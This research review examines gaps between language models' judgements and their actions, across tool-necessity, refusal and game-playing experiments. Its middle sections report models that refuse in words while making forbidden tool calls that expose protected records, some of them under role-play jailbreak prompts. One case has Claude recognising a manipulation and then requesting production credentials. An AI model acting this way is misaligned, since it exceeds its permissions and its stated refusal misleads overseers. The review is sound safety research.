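In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) questioned models directly instead of using probes. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,076 tasks. Some tasks, such as looking up live data, need a tool. Others, such as translation or summarising, don't. The rest combine both kinds, such as a question about the capital of France and today's weather there.

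In one prompt, the model sees the task and the available tools, and marks each tool as necessary or not. In a separate run, it receives the task and can use the tools freely. Li and colleagues compare both the judgement and the action with the correct set of tools, which gives four outcomes, since each can be right or wrong. They define a directional gap as

gap = share(right judgement, wrong action) − share(wrong judgement, right action).

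The gap is positive when the model's judgement is better than its actions and negative when it is worse. The table gives the percentages for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Judgement and action | Tool needed, direct | Tool needed, reasoning | No tool needed, direct | No tool needed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 53.23 | 92.16 | 6.28 | 4.77 |
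| Right judgement, wrong action | 43.87 | 4.31 | 1.76 | 19.85 |
| Wrong judgement, right action | 1.29 | 2.35 | 38.94 | 13.57 |
| Both wrong | 1.61 | 1.18 | 53.02 | 61.81 |
| Gap | +42.58 | +1.96 | −37.18 | +6.28 |

Where the task needed a tool, the gap fell from +42.58 to +1.96. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model turn a correct judgement into a call. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the reasoning version may have called tools more often in general. Where no tool was needed, it acted correctly on only 18% of tasks, compared with 45% for the direct version. Calling tools more often would close the gap on tasks that need them and cause more errors on tasks that don't. The direct version's correct judgements on tasks that needed a tool are also weak evidence that it recognised the need. It judged 97% of those tasks correctly but only 8% of the tasks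 that needed no tool, so it answered "necessary" almost regardless of the task.

The two versions are also separate releases, so their training may differ in ways other than reasoning. And reasoning didn't help every model. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it acts, yet its gap on tasks that needed a tool was +44.51.

Negative gaps appeared mainly on tasks that needed no tool, where GPT-4o had a gap of −22.11 and GPT-4.1 had one of −24.62. When asked, these models often said a tool was necessary, but when given the task, they more often did it themselves. Some models also had negative gaps on mixed tasks, including −11.69 for Qwen3-Max and −13.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Listing tools and then asking about each one may encourage a model to say yes. This supports Cheng and colleagues' worry that a direct question doesn't reveal the assessment a model makes during a task.

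GPT-5 is a better candidate for a real gap between judgement and action, because its judgements distinguished the two kinds of task. It was right on 93% of the tasks that needed a tool and 94% of those that didn't. Yet on 39% of the tasks that needed no tool, it judged correctly and called one anyway.

Even this needn't be a contradiction. The judgement prompt told the model to mark a tool as unnecessary if its own abilities were enough, whereas the action prompt contained only the task. A model can consistently hold that it doesn't need a translation tool and still use one. Li and colleagues also used the same labels for which tools are necessary for every model, so a call that counts as needless may have been sensible for a weaker model. Telling the model in both prompts to avoid unnecessary calls would separate these possibilities.

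### A tendency to call that comes from the prompt

A model might also make needless calls because it is inclined to call a tool before it has assessed anything. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked inside Qwen3-8B for the origin of the decision. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb and kept only the pairs where changing the verb changed the decision. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

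For 300 pairs, they subtracted the activations for the "discuss" type of request from those for the "write" type, at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt. The average difference is the *tool-call vector*:

μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss).

On 200 new pairs, adding μ turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it removed every call. Both were less reliable in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where adding μ turned 70% of text replies into calls and subtracting it suppressed about 37% of calls.

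Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to find out what makes the model likely to call a tool. A tool prompt usually describes the model's role and the tools, and includes a template for writing a call. The table gives the average probability of a call for neutral requests and for requests to analyse code.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to analyse |
|---|---|---|
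| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With only the template in the prompt, the model almost always started a call, even when the request was for analysis. The tool description made the model more selective. The tendency still depended on having a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions didn't trigger calls.

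The model therefore seems to call a tool by default, and a word like "discuss" suppresses the call. Gong and colleagues split the relevant layers' output into 655,360 components and removed the five that most strongly suppressed calls. The model then called a tool on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none. They found that suppression also predominated in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

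This could explain why Qwen3-8B uses a calculator on sums it can do reliably, if an easy sum doesn't suppress the call strongly enough. But Gong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model needed the tool, so the connection is a guess. This explanation also doesn't account for the missing searches on TruthfulQA. The changes in their main experiment aren't errors, because a text reply is a good response to "discuss this function".

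Irrelevant features of a prompt can also cause needless calls. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door, a list showing which key currently worked, and a tool for checking a key. Yin explained in the prompt that the check only repeated the list. The model checked first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of these it had already named the working key in its reply. When Yin preceded the task with an exchange in which the user said that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood", the model checked in none of 48 sessions. In another experiment, with two working keys, it checked in 9 of 12 sessions when the checking tool was listed first and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. The door opened in every one of these sessions, so counting only completed tasks would not have revealed the difference.

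## Refusing in words while making the forbidden call

A needless calculator call does little harm, but a forbidden call can expose patient records or change a student's grade before anyone reads the accompanying reply. A refusal is only text, and a model's output can contain both text and a tool call. Unless a developer has added a check, the harness carries out the call even when the text is a refusal, so the model has to omit the call to prevent the action.

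### Six models with access to protected records

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refuse in text and make the forbidden call anyway. In February 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 as assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field the model had four or five mock tools and received seven requests for data it should not access. Some requests used role-play or other known tricks, and others were direct. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, judged whether each call was forbidden.

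A run counts as a GAP case if it meets two conditions:

- the model's final reply contains a refusal and reveals no protected data;
- the model made at least one forbidden call during the run.

Cartagena and Teixeira repeated every request under three system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The neutral prompt only told the model to use its tools to help. The second also told it to verify authorisation before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The third encouraged it to call tools freely. The table gives the share of runs with a forbidden call and, in brackets, the share that were GAP cases.

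| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 26% (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% (21%) | 27% (7%) | 84% (28%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% (4%) | 43% (5%) | 76% (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% (4%) | 62% (7%) | 50% (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% (8%) | 36% (6%) | 75% (9%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% (7%) | 40% (4%) | 85% (8%) |

Most forbidden calls came without a refusal. But when a model did refuse in words, it had often made the call anyway. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Under the same prompt, Claude made a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs where it refused, and with the safety reminder this fell to 1.0%.

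Claude's figures are low mostly because it often made no tool calls, as in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek improved under the third prompt for a similar reason. It called fewer tools even though that prompt encouraged their use, and it is unclear why.

A mismatch between a model's words and its actions can have an innocent explanation, because the scoring uses the final reply, which the model writes after its last tool call. A model could query a database, see that the records are private and decline to pass them on. The query is still a violation, but the model may have made its judgement only after running it. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility.

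A third of the runs have a further problem. In those, the harness blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, and a model that has just received a denial will naturally write that it can't help. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases in all, of which 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking. So about half the cases came from the third of runs in which the harness said no first. The 511 remaining cases, in roughly 9,000 runs, are better evidence of a mismatch, though the doubt about timing applies to them too. (Blocking did not discourage the models measurably. They attempted forbidden calls about as often with it as without it.)

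Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training mainly rewards the wording of replies, and that models choose tool calls by a partly separate process. One of their arguments for this doesn't work. They say that safety reminders affected the text more readily than the calls, but their evidence is a comparison of runs with and without blocking, which doesn't test the effect of reminders. Their table shows that the reminder cut forbidden calls in all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points.

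The clearest contradiction is in a single transcript, where Claude stated its judgement before acting against it. Claude was managing computer infrastructure and received a request meant to persuade it to ignore security rules. In its reasoning, it identified the request as manipulation and resolved to follow proper practice. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production credentials. A control blocked the calls in that run, but most runs had no such control.

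Cartagena and Teixeira put 222 of Claude's 254 violations without blocking in the same category, in which the model recognises a risk and then acts. However, they sorted the violations with a keyword program, which also put 99% of all violations in the legal field in this category, perhaps because legal vocabulary resembles the vocabulary of risk. The transcript shows that the pattern exists, but 222 is not a reliable count of it.

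### A refusal in the same turn

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) looked for refusals in the same turn as the tool call, before the harness had sent anything back, so the tool's output could not have caused the refusals. They tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and gave each one a single tool, which fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. The models called the tool on 8–90% of these requests, and on 95–100% of requests to summarise the same pages.

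When the models called the tool on a harmful request, they also wrote a real refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The rate was 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 43.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and zero for Mistral-7B, which rarely called the tool. The refusal came after the call, and the same order may explain Sun's football example.

Fetching a page is also not harmful in itself, since a model could reasonably read the page to classify it or to decide how to answer. The calls are worrying because, on average across the models, 74.5% of those made on harmful requests ended in a harmful answer. However, this figure covers all such calls, with or without a refusal.

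A model that withholds the call has not necessarily refused, either. Mistral-7B made no call on 273 of the harmful requests, but it answered 64.5% of those harmfully from memory. To someone monitoring only tool calls, it would have looked like the safest of the seven models.

To find out what the decision depends on, Nawal and colleagues separated 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation (what the model should do with the topic) and a phrase that asks for detail. They then replaced each part with something neutral. Swapping the operation changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. Gong and colleagues similarly found that a single verb could decide whether the model made the call. Because the swaps changed both the harm and the verbs, it is hard to say how much of the effect is a response to harm and how much to certain verbs.

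Nawal and colleagues also tested whether a model's tendency to refuse in text affects whether it makes the call. With no tool available, they compared activations before refusals and before compliant answers, and took the average difference as a refusal direction. Compared with steering in a random direction, steering along the refusal direction when the model was about to call or not call the tool reduced calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was uninformative for the other three models. The steering strength was chosen separately for each model, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable.

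Training gave a similarly mixed result. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models the training carried over to tool calls:

| Model | Fall in calls on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 (8B) | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |

These models still called the tool on 95–99% of the harmless requests. Based on the rates in the main test, Llama would still call it on roughly half of the harmful requests, and the others on over a quarter. The results for the remaining four models can't be interpreted because two stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, one produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens, and one lost about a fifth of its calls on harmless requests. With one training run per model, we can say only that teaching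 a model to refuse in words sometimes changes what it does. Even that is hard to reconcile with two fully separate processes for text and tool calls.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

A gap of up to 66% appears in Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, but it measures something looser. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in matched groups of three. One prompt in each group is a plain chat message, the second makes the same request of a model with tools, and the third adds pressure. Half the groups are harmful and half are harmless. The measure is

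gap = (groups refused in chat and violated with tools) / (groups refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 290 of its 384 harmful chat prompts. When it received the matching requests with tools, it made a forbidden call in about 150 of those 290 cases, a gap of 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
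| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Pressure added little except in Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B. A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

The refusal and the call come from separate runs, so no model contradicted itself within a run. The comparison is like a side-channel judgement, but the two prompts match less closely because their wording also differs. The tool prompts name particular tools, while the chat prompts don't mention tools at all. A model might also refuse in chat because it has no means of carrying out the request, but that seems unlikely to explain much, since the models refused at most 1% of the harmless chat prompts they were tested on. We still can't tell whether the tools or the changed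 wording caused the gap, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

They then looked inside the models for a refusal signal, the direction that separates harmful from harmless chat prompts. It was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models. In all five, a weak signal predicted a forbidden call, with an AUROC of 0.76–0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt eliminated 13–34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few. When a forbidden call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were forbidden.

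So this direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on whether its action is safe. Its name is also doubtful for two of the models, because removing a direction that carried the decision to refuse should make a model refuse less. Instead, Qwen3-14B went from refusing 78% of harmful chat prompts to 94%, and Gemma also refused more. The models for which this explanation of the gap is weakest include Qwen, which has the largest gap of the five.

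### Whether the judgement moves the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested the link between judgement and action more directly. Each scenario gives the model a task, a set of facts and several tools in a simulated workspace. In one group of scenarios, the right decision depends on whether a recipient is authorised to receive some data. The model answers two questions about each scenario in separate prompts: whether to ALLOW or BLOCK a particular action (the judgement question) and which tool call to make next (the action question). In the main tests, the action always violates the organisation's policy but can be carried out, so the model has no practical reason to avoid it.

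They scored the answers without letting the model act. For the action question, they computed ℓ, the average log probability per token that the model assigns to each candidate call. The margin for the blocked call is

m = ℓ(blocked call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative),

where the sum runs over the alternatives. If the blocked call scores −0.5 and two alternatives score −1.0 and −1.5, the logarithm comes to −0.53 and the margin to about 0.03. A higher margin means a stronger preference for the blocked call.

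In 60 scenarios held back for testing, Qwen3-32B correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the blocked call in 16. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did so in all 60. Gemma's result looks like a fixed preference for that call, because a program that always chose it would score the same. The 60 scenarios consist of 20 versions each of three kinds of situation, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

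Such a disconnect could arise because the model loses the relevant information by the time it chooses an action. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the judgement question to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, then applied it unchanged to activations from the action question. They removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK, and tested the probe on kinds of situation it had not seen. The AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. These are the best values over all layers, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance. Still, the information seems to be present when the model chooses its action.

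Like any probe result, this doesn't show that the model uses the information, so they tested this by steering. For each training scenario, they calculated the small change in activations that would most strongly push the answer from ALLOW towards BLOCK, and averaged these changes into a judgement direction. They used the margin to build an action direction in the same way. They added each direction, scaled to the same size, to the activations at the last token of the prompt. Positive numbers in the table are shifts towards BLOCK or away from the blocked call.

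| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement direction, effect on judgement | 0.88 | 42.66 | 6.52 |
| Judgement direction, effect on action | 0.00199 | −0.00165 | 0.00066 |
| Action direction, effect on action | 0.09507 | 0.04567 | 0.06405 |
| Second row as a share of the third, ignoring sign | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

A push that clearly shifted the model's judgement affected its action 1.0–3.6% as much as a direct push on the action did, and in Gemma this small effect went in the wrong direction. When Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the push, its effect on the action stayed below 11% of that of a direct push.

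The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the action direction was built to move the margin and any other direction was bound to do worse. The judgement direction may also work mainly by making the word BLOCK more likely, without changing the assessment behind it. If so, we would hardly expect it to affect a choice between tool calls.

One bad direction can't be the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues compared the 16 dimensions that best captured the judgement changes across many scenarios with the 16 that best captured the action changes. In the layers where steering the action worked well, the two sets overlapped by about 1–3%, against 0.3% for random sets. When they estimated each set separately on two halves of the data, the two estimates overlapped by 42–55%, so the low figure isn't just noise. This is better evidence than the nearly perpendicular probe directions that Cheng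 and colleagues found for tool necessity, because those came from two sets of labels that were almost unrelated to begin with.

### When the written label changes

The two questions so far were in separate prompts, so a judgement made in one couldn't influence an action chosen in the other. Chen and colleagues put both in a single text, with "Safety judgment: BLOCK" first and "Final action:" later. They steered the activations just before the word BLOCK, but forced that word to stay the same in every run. If the internal judgement affects the action other than through the written word, this steering should change the action.

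Steering moved the judgement strongly towards BLOCK in all three models, but its effect on the action was not measurably different from that of a random push of the same size. Steering the action directly, at the later point, still worked. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table because it includes the random push. Its scope is narrow, however, because the intervention changed only one position in the text, and the model could still read the facts of the scenario when it chose its action. All the runs also already contained the word BLOCK, so a stronger judgement may have had little left to add.

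The last experiment swaps activations between two versions of each scenario instead of using calculated directions. One version is permitted and the other is forbidden, but they are otherwise identical. Chen and colleagues took the activations just before the judgement in each version and put them into the other, which gave 120 swaps per model. When they held the written judgement at BLOCK, the swaps had almost no effect on the action. They then let the written judgement follow from the swapped activations. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the written judgement, and in those the action preference moved by 0.135 towards the version that the activations came from. In the other 110, the preference did not change.

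Ten swaps is a small sample, and the label changed only once in Qwen and never in Gemma. But a separate test supports the same conclusion in all three models. Chen and colleagues wrote the judgement into the action prompt themselves and compared prompts containing BLOCK with prompts containing ALLOW. The difference in preference was 0.152 for Mistral, 0.132 for Qwen and 0.099 for Gemma, larger than the effect of steering the action directly in the main test. A judgement seems to influence these models' later actions mostly once it is written out and the model reads it like the rest of its input.

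If that is right, having the model write a verdict first and passing it to the action step lets the judgement influence the action, which it otherwise would not. The refusals that Nawal and colleagues counted could not have influenced the calls, because the model wrote them afterwards. The safety reminder in *Mind the GAP* told models to verify authorisation before calling any tool, and forbidden calls fell in all six models. But the reminder also told them to refuse, so we don't know how much checking first contributed to the drop.

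Passing on the label also carries a risk when the label is wrong. The test compared BLOCK with ALLOW, so part of the difference may come from ALLOW making the forbidden call more likely. If so, a model that wrongly wrote ALLOW could be more likely to make that call than one that wrote nothing.

It is also unclear how often the label would change what an agent does. Chen and colleagues scored fixed candidate calls in synthetic scenarios and did not execute them. A model's preference can shift substantially away from the blocked call and still rank it first. Claude wrote out its own warning and then asked for the credentials anyway, and the search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested kept searching even with a running count of their own "useless" verdicts in the prompt. A harness that withholds the call whenever the verdict is BLOCK needs only a correct verdict, even if the verdict barely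 affects the model's preference.

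## Working out the best move and playing another

The right action in the refusal tests depended on an organisation's policy, but in a simple game researchers can calculate the best move and check both a model's assessment and its action against it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

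The prompt places the model in a room with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The model has 50 presses and has to collect as much reward as it can, so it must divide them between the button that has given the best rewards so far and others that might be better.

### A score for every button

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm handles this trade-off by giving each button a score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In a simple form, the score of a button that the agent has pressed n times is

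score = average payoff + 1/√n.

Suppose an agent has pressed three buttons 14 times in all:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Green | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Red has the best record, but the algorithm presses blue because one press is weak evidence about blue's true average. If blue still averages 0.20 after four presses, its score drops to 0.70 and the algorithm presses another button. (The usual formula also includes a logarithm of the total number of presses, which slowly raises the bonus of a neglected button.) A button the agent has never pressed gets an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before comparing them.

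### Correct scores, wrong button

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model did this for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits. The researchers counted its calculation as correct ("knowing") if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off, since the model struggled with roots and logarithms.

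They sorted the actions ("doing") into three groups. An action was *optimal* if the model pressed the button with the highest true score, and *greedy* if it instead pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. All remaining actions were *other*.

The calculation was correct at 87% of steps (an appendix gives 89%, but the 2026 conference version also gives 87%). For those steps, the paper reports 21% optimal actions and 58% greedy ones. These are probably shares of all steps, because the paper gives their row total as 87%. If so, the model chose the optimal button after about 24% of correct calculations and the greedy one after about 67%.

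This is better evidence than the football question of a gap between judgement and action, because the model wrote its assessment before it acted and the prompt included instructions for using the result.

However, nearly all the reported gap consists of the model avoiding buttons it had never pressed. An action can count as greedy only while some button is still untried. Once the model has tried every button, the highest score among the tried buttons is also the highest score overall, so choosing that button counts as optimal. If the model had never pressed blue in the example, UCB would press blue, and the greedy action would be green.

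An untried button's score is also set to infinity by convention rather than calculated. The model may have ignored it and picked the largest finite score. That would still be a failure to follow the algorithm, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model can act on scores in general.

Counting steps also overstates the evidence, because a model that avoids one button for a whole run can repeat the same error at almost every step. In ordinary ten-button runs, where the prompt didn't mention UCB, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 6.5 buttons on average and hardly any new ones after the tenth step.

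Schmied and colleagues removed most of the problem by making the agent try every button once before choosing freely. The 27-billion-parameter model then came close to UCB's results, so it could evidently choose well among buttons it had already tried.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes brief reasoning and names a button. A program reads the name, presses the button and returns the payoff, or a penalty of 5 points if it finds no valid choice. Training then increases the probability of reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs.

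This lowered *regret*, the payoff an agent loses compared with always pressing the best button. The smaller model also tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, after trying fewer early in training. Before training, it tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history. Training cut the share of copied actions from 70% to 35% when the history repeated an action up to ten times, but the model still copied often when there were many more repetitions. Giving the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new button worked better, and raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

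The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence is indirect. The gap was measured in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the two smaller models were trained, and the reported improvements are in payoffs and exploration. A model can get higher payoffs without following its own calculations more closely. In another experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model learned to match UCB's regret by imitating its choices, whether or not the training examples included the calculations.

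A model can have lower regret without exploring properly. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB came to outperform it by exploiting known options more, and it recommends looking beyond average regret. Greedy choices can lower regret over a short run. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the untrained 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB, which uses its first 20 presses to try each button once.

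### When the calculation is usually wrong

The same test later gave a very different result. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. To check whether this training had narrowed the gap, they used three-armed bandits, again with 64 bandits and 50 steps.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B |
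|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct calculation and right arm | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Right arm, given a correct calculation | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Correct calculation but wrong arm | 8.0% | 8.2% |

The last row, which follows from the first two, shows that the trained model worked out the right arm but chose another as often as before training. It chose the right arm more often overall because it calculated correctly slightly more often and acted on the extra correct calculations. Wang and colleagues, however, take the third row as direct evidence that the gap shrank.

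These models failed mainly at the calculation. Picking one of three arms at random would be right a third of the time, so 13.7% is worse than guessing, presumably because many of the replies contained no usable scores. A rule that made a model follow its own scores would help little here, but it would have prevented most of Gemma 2 27B's errors. Code could also calculate the scores from the history of presses, so that neither model would have to.

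### Splitting regret into two parts

Schmied and colleagues' test treats an assessment as either right or wrong, but an agent can also be unsure of its situation. A poor move may then be the best one given what it believes. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these cases in their maze, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole map at every step and moves left, right, up or down.

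The separation needs estimates of the model's beliefs and its values. The belief estimate comes from probes trained to read the model's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together, the probes give a probability for each possible state of the maze. The values are estimated with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers values from choices. It assumes that the model tends to move to whichever neighbouring state it values most, and finds the values that make its actual moves most likely.

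Suppose the probes put the model in cell 1 with probability 0.8 and in cell 2 with probability 0.2, and the inferred values of two moves are as follows:

| Move | Value in cell 1 | Value in cell 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Right | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |

The model moves right, although under its belief moving up has an expected value of 8 and moving right only 5. The loss of 8 − 5 = 3 is the *belief-action gap*, R. If the model knew its cell, it could move up in cell 1 and right in cell 2, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The *value of perfect state information*, I, is the difference between this and the best it can expect without knowing its cell, 9.8 − 8 = 1.8. The total expected regret, Δ, is R + I = 9.8 − 5 = 4.8.

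In general, if v(s, a) is the value of move a in state s, and the averages run over the states the model might be in,

R = max over a of average v(s, a) − average v(s, move taken)

I = average of [max over a of v(s, a)] − max over a of average v(s, a)

Δ = R + I.

A large R means the model acted against its estimated belief, while a large I means the belief was too vague to support a good choice.

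Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made when forced to answer immediately with the moves it made after reasoning. The table gives the averages over 3,194 decisions, and over the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
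| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of state information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by about 40%, but total regret fell much less because the value of state information rose. On this measure, the model acted more consistently with its belief, but the belief became vaguer.

The decomposition is exact, but it relies on inferred values that predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, in states held out from the fitting. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. If the values describe the model's preferences poorly, many of its moves will look like mistakes even when they match what it prefers. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in R may only reflect a better fit.

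The vaguer belief could also be an artefact of which tokens the probes read. They read the last three before the move, and their exact accuracy on position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% after reasoning. By then, those tokens may carry information about the chosen move instead of the map. The model could still get its position from elsewhere in the prompt or from its own reasoning, so the drop doesn't show that it had become less sure of where it was.

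### When the move is settled

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's choice during reasoning by interrupting it at up to 80 points per decision and making it choose a move. The move it chose changed six times on average before settling. In the median case, it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the remaining 520 or so tokens did not change it. Other work also finds that models commit early. For example, Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool decisions before any reasoning had taken place.

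The model's preferred move usually changed without any correction to its view of the maze. At a sample of these points, Okcu and colleagues asked the model, on separate copies, six questions about its current state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times between neighbouring points, but an answer went from wrong to right or right to wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the preference went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers were right before and after. In the three clearest cases, the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked.

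Text in the prompt affected the model's action much more than edits to its activations did, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with BLOCK and ALLOW. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. This changed the preferred move every time when the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

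Writing the model's belief about the situation into the prompt may not be enough, because the model still has to turn that belief into a move, whereas the added sentence already named one.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this in games where a player has to guess something hidden. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b.

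For the two-action game, there is a simple rule that turns a belief into a move. Suppose A pays 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B pays 3 and 6. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, then

A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

B is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9

and the best response is A.

Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to read each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy, then calculated the best response to that estimate. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, while the best response to its estimate would have covered more than 97%.

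They also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt and let the model choose. This changed the models' choices a great deal, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs across the three games, and sometimes the models did better without the belief in the prompt.

This result counts against exposing a belief and leaving the choice to the model. In the two-action game, play is nearly optimal when a fixed calculation turns the estimate into an action, but it does not reliably improve when the model reads the same estimate and decides. The second setup lacks a rule for turning the estimate into an action. The model can react strongly to the text but in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount, so developers who log a signal and see the model respond to it could easily mistake that response for good use of the signal.

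One source of error was a bias toward the letter A, which was unrelated to Llama's beliefs. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not remove it.

The 95% figure makes the failure look more uniform than it was. It compares the best response with the model's whole distribution over actions, so a model that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 still counts as falling short. The conclusion also held when Sobotka and colleagues used only each model's most likely action. They also drew the payoffs at random, so in half of the games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Choosing well in those games requires no belief about the opponent,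 so a poor choice is a failure to read the payoff table.

It is also doubtful that the models acted on the decoded belief. In the two-action game, steering them along the probe's direction brought their play closer to the intended behaviour in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In another test, the models had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the version where the type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen directly from the payoffs and the earlier rounds, without settling on a type.

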